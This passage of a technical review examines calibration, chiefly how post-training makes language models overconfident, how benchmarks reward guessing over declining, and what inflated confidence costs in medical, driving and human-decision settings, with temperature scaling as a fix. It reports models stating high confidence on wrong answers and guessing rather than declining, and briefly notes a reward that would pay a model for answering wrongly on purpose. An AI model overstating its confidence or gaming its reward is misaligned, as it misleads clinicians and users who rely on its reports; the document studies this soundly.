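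In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) measured the calibration of 180 image classifiers from 16 families. Vision Transformers and MLP-Mixers were among the best calibrated. MLP-Mixers also work on patches of an image but use ordinary feed-forward layers instead of attention, so a network can be well calibrated with or without attention.

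Within most families, larger models had a slightly higher ECE but were much more accurate. The larger of two Vision Transformers had an ECE of 0.017 and an error rate of 11.8%, compared with 0.010 and 19.4% for the smaller one. On images with added blur, noise and other damage, however, larger models were better calibrated in most families. The amount of pretraining data made little difference to calibration. After temperature scaling corrected the overall level of confidence, one convolutional network had an ECE of 0.0185 whether it was pretrained on 1.3 million images or 300 million.

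In one family of convolutional networks, Minderer and colleagues could make more accurate models look either better or worse calibrated by changing the number of bins. They relied on comparisons that accounted for accuracy and confirmed the main pattern with NLL and the Brier score.

Some newer image classifiers are underconfident. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) found this on ImageNet for ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, and for the Transformers BEiT and EVA. ConvNeXt had an ECE of 0.094 at 86.2% accuracy, compared with 0.038 at 81.8% for an older Vision Transformer. A vision Transformer that Hui and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 must have been mostly underconfident too. Its ECE was 0.038, but it was wrong on only 0.8% of images, so overconfidence can account for at most 0.008 of that.

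Training methods are a likely reason for the newer models' underconfidence. Minderer and colleagues showed that label smoothing, which replaces a target of 100% for the correct answer with a slightly lower one, makes networks underconfident. The loss is then no longer lowest at complete certainty, so training no longer keeps pushing the logits up. Hekler and colleagues did not isolate the cause in these models, which also differ in pretraining and data augmentation.

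Hekler and colleagues' results on medical images are less favourable to Transformers. They fine-tuned two pretrained convolutional networks and two pretrained Transformers on four datasets (ultrasound images, chest X-rays, retinal scans and photographs of skin lesions), which ranged from 780 to about 109,000 images. The convolutional networks were more accurate and better calibrated on all four. Hekler and colleagues suggest that convolutional filters suit medical images because they respond to local detail. If so, the Transformers' poorer calibration would reflect a mismatch between architecture and data rather than a general tendency of attention to inflate confidence.

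Making a model larger does not fix overconfidence either. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) tested three model families, InternVL3, LLaVA-NeXT and Qwen3-VL, on questions about medical images. Every model was overconfident, and the larger ones were no less so. Such models usually go through instruction tuning after pretraining, so the result does not show which stage of training caused the overconfidence.

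For text, the evidence points away from pretraining as the cause of overconfidence. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) measured how confident language models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters were in the meaning of their answers, regardless of wording. Base models, which have had only pretraining, were reliably calibrated when they answered directly in a few words or a sentence, but not when they reasoned step by step first.

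These pretrained models are large, use dot-product attention and train with cross-entropy, yet they avoid the overconfidence that cross-entropy produces in small classifiers. The derivative of the loss suggests that mistakes on the training data keep their logits from growing too large. Even a very large model keeps making these mistakes because much of the pretraining text appears only once or a few times, and several next words are often plausible. The study did not find the instruction-tuned versions similarly well calibrated, whether they answered briefly, in a sentence or after step-by-step reasoning.

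## How post-training makes language models more confident

A pretrained language model only continues text. Developers turn it into an assistant through post-training, which has up to three stages. Instruction tuning trains the model on example requests paired with good answers. Preference training steers it towards answers that people rate highly. Reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers rewards it for solving problems, mostly in mathematics and code.

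OpenAI's report on GPT-4 showed that the pretrained model's probabilities on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy, but no longer did after reinforcement learning. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, found the same pattern in newer models. They compared pretrained and post-trained versions of six open models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families on MMLU. They measured confidence in two ways, using the probabilities of the four answer letters and asking the models for a percentage for each option in turn. The table gives averages over the six models.

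| Version | Accuracy | ECE, token probabilities | ECE, stated percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 68.1% | 0.06 | 0.39 |
| Post-trained, plain prompt | 71.8% | 0.19 | 0.55 |
| Post-trained, chat format | 72.9% | 0.22 | 0.61 |

Post-training made the models more accurate but more than tripled the calibration error of their token probabilities. The chat format, which separates the user's turns from the assistant's, accounts for only a small part of the increase. The confidence percentages the models stated were poorly calibrated even before post-training, so the good calibration of pretrained models applies only to their token probabilities. The post-trained versions had been through several stages of training, so it is unclear from this comparison which stage increased the error.

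### Instruction tuning

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a short argument for why pretraining yields calibrated probabilities. The argument considers all texts to which the model gives more than some threshold probability. Their probabilities can be multiplied by a factor s, with all probabilities then rescaled to sum to one. If the model gives these texts too much total probability, an s slightly below 1 lowers the cross-entropy loss. At a minimum of the loss, no such adjustment can lower it further, so the total probability of these texts must match how often they occur. This condition is weaker than an ECE of zero, and the argument assumes a network flexible enough to make the adjustment.

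Instruction tuning minimises the same loss as pretraining, so the argument applies again, but only to texts like the example answers. People or other models write these answers, which may contain facts the model never learned in pretraining. To fit such an answer, the model must give a high probability to a specific name or date it had no basis for choosing, and this tendency can carry over to new questions. Kalai and colleagues cite an experiment in which fine-tuning on new facts first lowered the rate of made-up answers and later raised it.

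### Preference training

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. The language model then learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that people often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and that reward models inherit this bias. Leng and colleagues, cited by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, found that reward models often give higher scores to high-confidence answers, whether or not they are correct. A language model can therefore raise its score by sounding more confident.

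Maximising a reward can raise confidence even when the reward is unbiased. Suppose a model can't distinguish between the questions in a group, each with two options, and the first option is right in 60% of them. Let q be the probability the model assigns to the first option. The average cross-entropy loss is −0.6 log q − 0.4 log(1 − q), which is lowest at q = 0.6. If the model instead gets a reward of 1 for each correct answer, the average reward is 0.6q + 0.4(1 − q), or 0.4 + 0.2q, which is highest at q = 1. The model then ends up with a confidence of 1 and an accuracy of 0.6.

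To keep the model close to its version before reinforcement learning, developers usually subtract a penalty from the reward, equal to a constant λ times the KL divergence between the two versions. If the model in the example starts at q = 0.6 and λ is 0.1, the penalized reward is highest at q = 0.92, so the penalty limits the sharpening without preventing it.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains on the comparisons themselves. Let Δ be the amount by which training has raised the log-probability of the preferred answer, minus the same amount for the rejected one. For each pair, the loss and its slope are

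L(Δ) = −log σ(βΔ)

dL/dΔ = −β σ(−βΔ)

where β is a positive constant and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The slope is negative for every Δ, so widening the gap always lowers the loss, much as larger logits do for a correctly classified example. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, argue that this drives a model towards certainty even about facts it never learned. The slope alone does not prove that. The gap can also widen because the rejected answer becomes less likely, and it stops growing if raters disagree about similar pairs.

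Huang and colleagues tested their explanation by capping the gap, with a lower cap where the original model was less certain. They trained Mistral-7B for ten passes over the preference data and counted its confident errors on 22,267 factual questions. A confident error is a wrong answer whose tokens have a geometric mean probability of at least 0.95. Between the first and eighth passes, confident errors rose from 1,630 to 2,409 with standard DPO but stayed nearly flat with the cap, going from 1,591 to 1,559. However, ECE rose from 0.28 to 0.36 by the tenth pass even with the cap, compared with 0.41 without it, so the widening gap explains only part of the miscalibration.

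### Reinforcement learning on checkable answers

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces human judgement with a program that checks the final answer. A common algorithm, GRPO, samples a group of answers to each question and scores each one by

A = (r − m) / s

where r is the answer's reward, m is the group's average reward and s is the standard deviation. It then makes answers with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely. If five of eight answers are correct, each correct one scores 0.77 and each wrong one −1.29. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average and the question teaches the model nothing. GRPO therefore puts no direct pressure on mistakes that the model already makes nearly every time.

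In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B on mathematics and tested it on AIME24, a set of 30 competition problems, with eight samples per problem. Average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, though they do not specify whether confidence in this run was a token probability or a figure the model stated. Accuracy also improved, but by less. The positive calibration error, which is ECE restricted to bins where confidence exceeds accuracy, was already large at 0.312 and rose moderately to 0.362. Overconfidence is common on such problems, and the existing models they tested on AMC, another competition set, all had an ECE above 0.3.

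Ma and colleagues also claim to prove that rewarding only correctness leads a model to put all its probability on one correct solution. Their proof shows only that this is one way to maximize the reward. Spreading probability over several correct solutions earns the same reward, so something else must cause the model to concentrate on one.

*Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (Tomihari, 2026) proposes an explanation for why reinforcement learning makes language models more confident. The final vectors that a language model computes for different inputs tend to point in similar directions. Their average cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, was 0.61 in Pythia-2.8B and 0.66 in Qwen2.5-3B. An update that makes a sampled token more likely in one context therefore tends to make it more likely in others. Most sampled tokens are ones the model already favoured,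 so rewarding them strengthens its existing preferences.

### Benchmarks that give no credit for "I don't know"

Benchmark scores influence which training methods developers adopt and which models they release. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine give "I don't know" no more credit than a wrong answer. A guess with a 30% chance of being right then earns 0.3 points on average, while declining to answer earns nothing. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from SimpleQA, a set of factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini got more than three quarters of the questions wrong but still scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer.

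Their remedy is to write the scoring rule into the question. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and an error costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is a chosen threshold. With a chance p of being right, answering earns on average

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

which is positive only if p is greater than t. At t = 0.75 an error costs 3 points, so an answer with a 60% chance of being right loses 0.6 points on average, and one with an 80% chance gains 0.2.

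These incentives explain inflated probabilities less well than they explain why models answer questions they should decline, because a model could guess and still give its guess a probability of 30%. Declining also requires some departure from the probabilities learned in pretraining. For example, when a calibrated pretrained model is asked for a birthday it hasn't learned, it spreads its probability over the days of the year, so any date it generates is almost certainly wrong.

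### Confident errors from stage to stage

Tülu 3 is built on Llama 3.1 8B, and its developers published a version after every stage of post-training. Huang and colleagues tested all the versions on their 22,267 questions, with the same 0.95 threshold on token probabilities. The last column of the table is calculated from the two before it.

| Tülu 3 after | Confident and right | Confident and wrong | Wrong, as a share of confident answers |
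|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 6.5% | 0.28% (63 answers) | 4% |
| Instruction tuning | 13.3% | 1.16% (258) | 8% |
| DPO | 21.3% | 2.79% (621) | 12% |
| RLVR | 24.6% | 3.83% (852) | 13% |

Huang and colleagues emphasise that confident errors became 13.7 times as common, but much of that increase came from the model giving more confident answers overall, most of them right. The last column is a better guide to calibration. If we treat the token score as a confidence, a calibrated model should be wrong on at most 5% of these confident answers. The pretrained model met that standard, but the final model's error rate was nearly three times the 5% limit. Instruction tuning and DPO each added roughly four percentage points to the error rate, and RLVR added two.

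In five other pairs of pretrained and post-trained models, confident errors were 10 to 35 times as common in the post-trained model. The direction of the change is more reliable than its size, because the paper's counts for the same model vary. For Qwen3-8B, the increase is 35-fold in one comparison and 10-fold in another.

Answer length can also distort the count of confident errors. In Zephyr, a model built on Mistral-7B, the count fell from 186 to 13 after instruction tuning and then rose to 655 after DPO. Huang and colleagues attribute the drop to the instruction-tuned model's full-sentence answers, whose many possible wordings pulled the average token probability below 0.95.

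### When supervised training helps

Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, judge supervised fine-tuning much more favourably. They trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Instruct on identical data with supervised fine-tuning, GRPO and DPO, and tested them on seven tasks. For multiple-choice and labelling tasks, they measured confidence as the probability of the chosen label. For open questions, they asked the model whether its answer was correct and used the probability of "Yes".

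| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

Supervised training greatly improved both calibration and the separation of right answers from wrong ones. The model had already been through reinforcement learning, and further GRPO and DPO slightly lowered its ECE, so this experiment doesn't show that GRPO and DPO cause overconfidence, as Xie and colleagues also conclude they do. They attribute the lower ECE to higher accuracy, since confidence remained bunched near 0 and 1.

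Xie and colleagues' results probably differ from Tülu 3's because the training data and starting models were different. Cross-entropy calibrates a model on the kind of data it trains on. Xie and colleagues' data covered all seven test tasks, including the questions about whether an answer was correct, whereas Tülu 3 was trained on a general mix of 940,000 instruction examples and tested on trivia. Xie and colleagues also started from a miscalibrated model, while Tülu 3 started from a pretrained model with little calibration error to remove. Supervised training can therefore repair calibration on tasks with labelled examples, but it is not guaranteed to do so on other tasks.

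The choice of training target also affects calibration. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes supervised training that teaches a model to state its confidence, using targets derived from its own sampled answers. Adding this step before reinforcement learning improved calibration across 16 benchmarks. Unlike example answers written by others, these targets reflect what the model itself can answer.

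### Confidence stated in words

Rewarding a model only for correctness gives it no incentive to state its confidence accurately. If its answer has a chance p of being right, the expected reward is p whatever confidence c it states. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses rewards that depend on both correctness and stated confidence. One, proposed by Damani and colleagues, subtracts the Brier penalty from the correctness reward, so a right answer earns 1 − (1 − c)² and a wrong one earns −c². The expected reward is highest at c = p, where it equals p², so the model gains by being right more often and by accurately stating its chance of being right. With the Brier penalty alone, the model could earn more by answering wrongly on purpose. At p = 0.6, stating its confidence accurately would earn −0.24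 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero would earn 0.

Ma and colleagues found that the combined reward lowered accuracy in practice, although in theory it should not. They attribute the loss to a conflict between accuracy and calibration during training. When a model is overconfident but tends to be more confident in its right answers, a training step that lowers its confidence also tends to lower its accuracy. They avoided the conflict by rewarding the solution tokens and the stated-confidence tokens separately. On five mathematics benchmarks, Qwen3-8B's average ECE fell from 0.435 to 0.128, with accuracy similar to that of ordinary GRPO.

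Stated confidence also depends on who appears to have given the answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed their six post-trained models the same answers, once as the model's own reply and once as part of the user's message. Confidence was higher for the model's "own" answers by 15.8 percentage points when measured as the probability of "true", 18.1 as a stated percentage and 26.8 on a verbal scale from "very low" to "very high". Presenting an answer as the user's also improved ECE, but almost anything that lowered confidence would have done so, because the models rated all four options for each question and three of them were wrong.

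In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of a network that inflate stated confidence. They had Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct answer factual questions and then rate their confidence from 0 to 99. They then traced which internal connections carried the models' preference for high ratings, using cases where replacing a confident wrong answer with the correct one sharply lowered that preference. About 3,000 of more than 500,000 connections, mainly in the middle and late layers, carried most of it. Removing them cut the preference by 74% to 79%.

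Adjusting the activity of ten components in this circuit lowered ECE on one set of questions from 0.492 to 0.111 in the Qwen model and from 0.570 to 0.020 in the Llama model. A weaker adjustment to the Llama model left ECE higher, at 0.063, but gave a better Brier score (0.146 instead of 0.161), so the last part of the fall in ECE may reflect ratings collapsing towards a constant. Both models had been post-trained, so we can't tell from the circuits whether post-training created the inflation, only where it arises.

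### What a posterior over parameters can correct

A posterior over parameters accounts for uncertainty that comes from limited data. It does not by itself correct the effect of a training objective that rewards confidence, because that objective can push every model sampled from the posterior towards the same wrong answer.

Huang and colleagues found a similar lack of disagreement when they took questions that a post-trained model had got wrong with high confidence and sampled ten new answers to each. In 68.4% of cases, the model kept giving the same wrong answer. This shows how stable such errors can be, although it doesn't test Bayesian averaging because the samples came from a single network. A Bayesian adapter trained on top of a frozen assistant starts from that assistant's inflated probabilities.

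Anyone adapting a post-trained model should therefore measure its calibration on labelled examples from the task, using the kind of confidence that users or software will rely on. If confidence is consistently too high, they should first rescale it or change the training objective, because only then can a comparison show how much a Bayesian posterior adds.

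## What overconfidence costs in safety-critical use

Overconfidence does harm when it changes a decision. For example, a hospital that uses a model to answer clinical questions must decide whether to act on each answer or ask a doctor. If the hospital bases that decision on the model's stated confidence, and that confidence is too high, it will act on doubtful answers without asking a doctor.

### When to act and when to defer

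Let C_e be the cost of acting on a wrong answer and C_d the cost of deferring, which means handing the case to a person. Acting on a right answer costs nothing. If the answer has a probability p of being right, acting costs (1 − p)·C_e on average. That is less than C_d when

p > 1 − C_d / C_e

If an error carries a loss of 100 and deferring a loss of 5, the system should act only when the model's confidence is above 0.95. Suppose the model assigns 0.97 confidence to a group of cases but is right on only 85% of them. The expected loss from acting, calculated from that confidence, is 3 per case, so the system acts. The actual expected loss is 15, compared with 5 for deferring.

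Some overconfidence is harmless. If a model states 0.99 and is right 96% of the time, its stated confidence and its accuracy are both above the threshold, so the decision doesn't change. Underconfidence can increase the expected loss too. If a model states 0.90 and is right 98% of the time, the rule defers, for a loss of 5, when acting would have an expected loss of 2. But underconfidence can add at most 5 to the expected loss on a case, the full loss from deferring, while overconfidence can add up to 95.

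The rule also assumes that the person who takes over makes no mistakes. If a doctor gets 2% of the deferred cases wrong, the expected loss from deferring rises to 7 and the threshold drops to 0.93.

Calibration makes the rule safe but may not make the model useful. If we correct the example model's confidence to 0.85 on every case, the rule defers all of them at a cost of 5 each. Suppose the confidence could also separate the half of cases that the model gets right 99% of the time from the half it gets right 71% of the time. Acting on the first half and deferring the second would lower the average cost to 3 per case. This is why it helps to rank cases by how likely the model is to be wrong. The ranking is all that matters when staff can recheck only a fixed share of answers, such as the least certain tenth.

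Both properties can fail on inputs unlike the ones used to measure them, so many applications also need confidence to drop on unfamiliar inputs. A method can meet one of these requirements without meeting the others.

### Medical questions

Much of the medical evidence comes from exam questions. In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) gave five models 500 multiple-choice questions from MedMCQA, which is drawn from Indian medical entrance exams, and asked for a confidence with each answer. They then repeated the test with the correct option replaced by "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". The table leaves out Llama 3, whose figures for the second test contradict each other.

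| Model | Accuracy | Stated confidence | Wrong at a confidence of 0.8 or more | Declined, correct option removed | Stated confidence, correct option removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 82.8% | 0.81 | 3.4% | 19.2% | 0.69 |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% | 0.91 | 18.0% | 38.2% | 0.86 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 70.6% | 0.90 | 24.8% | 36.8% | 0.87 |
| Mistral-7B | 49.8% | 0.99 | 49.8% | 23.8% | 1.00 |

On the ordinary questions, GPT-4o's confidence exceeded its accuracy by 12.5 percentage points and Mistral-7B's by 49, while GPT-5 was slightly underconfident. Under the deferral rule, a threshold of 0.8 suits a task where the penalty is 100 for an error and 20 for deferring. On such a task, GPT-4o's confident errors alone would add an average penalty of 18 per question, almost as much as the 20 from deferring every question.

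GPT-5 was no longer well calibrated on the second test. It declined to answer only 19% of the time, and its average confidence was still 0.69. The test is somewhat unfair, because "insufficient information" is arguably the wrong choice when a model can produce the missing answer, and "none of the above" would have been a better option. Even so, a user would have seen only a modest drop in confidence on questions where nearly every answer was wrong.

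Tahermazandarani and colleagues also added prompt warnings that clinical details might be missing, and counted it as a failure that confidence hardly changed. That criticism is weaker because the warnings removed no information from the questions and accuracy hardly changed, so calibration did not require lower confidence.

Calibration also varies between medical fields. In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026) tested six models on 100 MedMCQA questions from each of 20 specialties. Averaged over the models, ECE ranged from 0.041 for questions about skin to 0.141 for social and preventive medicine, where the models were systematically overconfident. Gemini 2.5 was more accurate than Claude Sonnet 4.5 (90.4% against 88.6%), but it was overconfident and its ECE was higher (0.094 against 0.060).

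With only 100 questions, even a perfectly calibrated model with 89% accuracy would have an ECE of about 0.025 by chance with a single bin, and more with several. The figure for skin may therefore be mostly noise, but the one for preventive medicine is too large to be explained that way. Boie and colleagues overstate what an ECE of 0.10 means when they equate it with at least one confidently wrong recommendation in ten. A model that gives every answer a confidence of 0.60 and is right half the time has the same ECE but makes no confident errors. The models in both studies are at least a year old, and their successors may behave differently.

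A high ECE can come from underconfidence, as with some newer image classifiers. *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) tested models on multiple-choice questions about patient records. Llama-3.1-70B was right 95.7% of the time with an ECE of 0.123, and Llama-3.3-70B was right 95.0% of the time with an ECE of 0.039. Llama-3.1-70B was wrong on only 4.3% of questions, so most of its ECE must come from underconfidence.

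### Finding the errors worth checking

A clinic that rechecks only the answers a model is unsure of needs the model to be less confident when it is wrong. *Performance of the Large Language Models on the Chinese National Nurse Licensure Examination* (2025) tested GPT-4o on 237 questions and counted a confidence score of 8 or more as high. GPT-4o gave high scores to 165 of its 166 right answers and 67 of its 71 wrong ones. The difference is statistically significant (P = 0.03) but nearly useless in practice, because a supervisor who checked only the answers scored below 8 would have caught four errors and missed 67.

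*Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs* (2026) found a similar weakness in models that explain radiology reports to patients. The correlation between stated certainty and accuracy was at most 0.124, so certainty explained at most about 1.5% of the variation in accuracy. Grok rated its certainty 10 out of 10 on 69% of its answers. The mistakes included omitting a new blood clot and reporting a rib fracture that the radiologist's text did not confirm, apparently because the patient's age and history made one likely. For questions about medical images, *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* found that larger models were generally more accurate, but their AUROC did not improve correspondingly.

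Software that can read a model's token probabilities has a somewhat better signal than the confidence the model states. On 2,487 questions from US medical exams, *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (2025) found lower Brier scores with token probabilities than with stated confidence for every model tested. For GPT-4o, the score fell only from 0.10 to 0.09.

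All of these medical studies graded answers but did not follow patients, so they establish a risk from which we can only infer harm.

### Driving and robots

A self-driving car usually has to brake when its model is uncertain, because there is no time to get a second opinion. The decision depends on the probability of the dangerous possibility, even when another is far more likely. If hitting a person is 10,000 times as bad as braking needlessly, the car should brake whenever the probability of a person in the road exceeds about 0.0001. A camera model that gives "no person" a confidence of 0.999 still leaves a probability of 0.001 that someone is there, which is ten times the threshold, so the car should brake.

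Probabilities this small are very hard to verify. To rule out an error rate of one in 10,000 at the 5% significance level, a tester needs about 30,000 independent "no person" predictions without an error, and successive video frames are far from independent. The relative weights given here to a collision and a moment's braking are invented, and the harm is inferred from the rule, but any realistic weights would lead to the same difficulty.

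Vehicles also encounter scenes that nobody thought to include in the training data, such as an overturned lorry. Good calibration on familiar streets does not protect against overconfidence in these scenes, so the model mainly needs to warn when an input is unfamiliar. The tests by Minderer and colleagues on blurred and noisy photographs cover only part of this problem, because blur and noise change a picture's quality rather than its content.

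*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) gives GPT-6.2 Astra a score of 79 and Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 75 on AA-Robotics, an early test of how well language models understand, plan and act in the physical world. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models can now do most of the test's basic tasks. However, the score measures capability, not whether a robot would stop before an action that was likely to fail.

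### People who rely on stated confidence

When a person makes the final decision, they might learn from experience to discount an overconfident model. *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026) tested this with 200 people. In each of 50 trials, a participant saw an animation of coloured dots, then a simulated AI's judgement of which colour had the most dots, along with its stated confidence. The participant judged whether the AI was right and immediately learned the answer. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so the stated confidence was the only useful clue.

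The AI was right half the time. In the overconfident version, its average confidence works out to about 0.69, which is 19 percentage points too high. Participants accepted 62% of this version's wrong answers in the first ten trials and 19% in the last ten. For a version whose confidence was not shifted upward, the figures were 48% and 18%. The overconfidence misled people at first, but they learned to correct for it almost completely.

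Li and Steyvers describe this learning with a formula for v, the chance of being right that a participant infers from a stated confidence c:

log(v / (1 − v)) = b + w · log(c / (1 − c))

Here b is the participant's general trust in the AI, and w is their sensitivity to its confidence. Both change after each trial in proportion to the participant's error. At the start, b averaged 0.60 and w averaged 0.69, so a person with average values reads a stated 50% as 65% and a stated 90% as 89%. New users therefore accept high confidence almost as stated, and overconfidence does the most damage when stated confidence is high.

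The experiment made learning unusually easy. Participants got feedback after every trial, whereas a doctor may learn weeks later, or never, whether a diagnosis was right. The AI's confidence also separated right from wrong answers so well that an ideal observer could have judged 97% of them correctly. GPT-4o's confidence scores on the nursing exam separate them far less well. When Li and Steyvers reversed the signal, so that high confidence meant the AI was probably wrong, 44% of participants failed to learn the pattern. Users who get regular feedback can correct for a misleading level of confidence themselves, provided the AI is reliably more confident in its right answers than its wrong ones, but users without feedback need the level to be right from the start.

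Misplaced reliance on a decision-support system can lead clinicians to a wrong diagnosis. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (2026), clinicians were right 62.5% of the time when the system suggested the correct diagnosis and 40.0% when it suggested a wrong one. Some of that gap may arise because cases that mislead the system are also hard for people. The clinicians' confidence did not track whether the system was right. The experiment observed wrong decisions directly, but it tested wrong advice in general rather than overconfident advice, because the system did not yet show how certain it was.

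Showing users a model's uncertainty does not always help. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) found that marking uncertainty on individual tokens made people agree with the AI more often without making them better at detecting its errors. Marking uncertain relations within an answer led people to click fewer links and run fewer web searches, apparently because they relied on the markings instead.

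### Guessing instead of declining

A model that answers factual questions without supervision can limit the damage by declining when it doesn't know. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often models guess instead. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* asks factual questions on subjects including health, law and software engineering, and defines a "hallucination rate" as

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly right answers + questions not attempted)

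In October 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported rates of 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. In November, Artificial Analysis reported 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol. GPT-6.2 Astra was second only to Claude Fable 5.2 in accuracy on the same test, but it usually guesses when it lacks the answer.

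These rates measure guessing and are calculated without using stated confidence. Suppose two models each answer 60 questions correctly, get 20 wrong and decline 20. Both have a hallucination rate of 50%. If one states 0.75 confidence on every answer, it is calibrated, because 60 of its 80 answers are right, while the other is badly overconfident if it states 0.99. The rate also leaves correct answers out of the denominator, so a model with 90 right and 10 wrong scores worse than one with 10 right, 45 wrong and 45 declined.

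How often a model guesses can change while its knowledge stays much the same. On an earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the rate fell from 92% to 51% with the release of GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose only modestly.

Artificial Analysis also reports a net score, which subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones. In November 2025, all but three models were more likely to answer a difficult question wrongly than correctly (Artificial Analysis, 2025). The best models now score well above zero. But the net score weights errors and right answers equally, which corresponds to a deferral threshold of 0.5. The threshold of 0.95 from the earlier example corresponds to a penalty of 19 points per error. The last column below applies that penalty to the October results. The shares of wrong answers, and the accuracy of Claude Opus 5.5, are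 calculated from the published rates and scores.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Net score | Score with a penalty of 19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 5% | 54 | about −30 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 48 | about −260 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 46 | about 8 |

Declining every question would score 0, so only Argon, which has the lowest net score of the three, would be worth using with this penalty for errors. The comparison is harsh on the other two, because their instructions didn't mention such a large penalty, and they might have declined more often if it had been included. How much that would help depends on whether they can distinguish their doubtful answers from their sound ones, which a hallucination rate doesn't measure.

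## Simple corrections to try first

If a network is overconfident only because its logits are too large, a correction that takes less than a second to fit can remove most of the overconfidence. A Bayesian method is worth using only if it does better than such simple corrections. Temperature scaling and per-input temperatures rescale the logits of a single network. Deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout average several predictions, which can also lower confidence on inputs where the predictions disagree.

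### Temperature scaling

To apply temperature scaling, a developer runs the trained network once on labelled examples it has not seen, stores the logits and searches for the temperature T that gives the lowest average NLL. For any later input with logits z, the probabilities are

p = softmax(z / T)

The earlier logits of 4, 2 and 0 gave a confidence of 0.87. Suppose that on held-out examples with these logits, the first answer is right 67% of the time, the second 24% and the third 9%. The NLL is then lowest at T = 2, where it is 0.83, compared with 0.99 at T = 1. At T = 2 the confidence falls to 0.67, which matches the accuracy.

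Real held-out examples have many different logits, but temperature scaling applies the same T to all of them. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) shows that at the best T, the average NLL equals the value expected if the model's probabilities were true. Overconfidence on some examples can therefore offset underconfidence on others.

The search for the temperature T provably has a single best answer as long as the network gets at least one held-out example wrong. If it gets none wrong, the NLL keeps falling as T approaches zero, and the correction makes the network completely certain. A network with 99% accuracy has a 37% chance of making no mistakes on 100 examples, so a small held-out set is risky for an accurate network. Forbidding values of T below 1 prevents this, but it also rules out correcting an underconfident network.

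Guo and colleagues used 5,000 held-out images to fit T for their 110-layer network on CIFAR-100. The search took about ten steps, and ECE fell from 0.165 to 0.013. They also tried matrix scaling, which multiplies the logits by a full matrix and adds a constant to each. With 100 classes, this means fitting 10,100 numbers. Matrix scaling overfitted the held-out images and raised ECE to 0.255.

Temperature scaling also works for software that receives only a model's probabilities, not its logits. Raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to sum to one is equivalent to dividing the logits by T. The "temperature" setting in chatbots applies the same operation to the probabilities for each token, but users choose its value by hand to vary the text, so it does not calibrate the probabilities.

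### Where one temperature is not enough

Temperature scaling never changes the predicted answer, so it corrects no mistakes. With two possible answers, it also preserves the order of the confidences, which leaves AUROC unchanged, though with more answers the order can shift a little. It also doesn't detect unfamiliar inputs. If a strange image produces logits of 4, 2 and 0, the network's confidence will be 0.67 at T = 2, however inaccurate it is on such images.

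Temperature scaling can also fail when familiar inputs change. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested 16 image encoders, several of them Transformers, on satellite and aerial pictures. They kept each encoder frozen, trained a linear classifier on its output and fitted the temperature T on 400 clear images. Simulated cloud of medium severity cut average accuracy from 84% to 34%. For the encoders pretrained on satellite or aerial images, ECE on the cloudy images was 0.400 without temperature scaling and 0.403 with it. These encoders had an ECE of only 0.034 on clear images, so T was probably close to 1 and would have changed their confidence very little.

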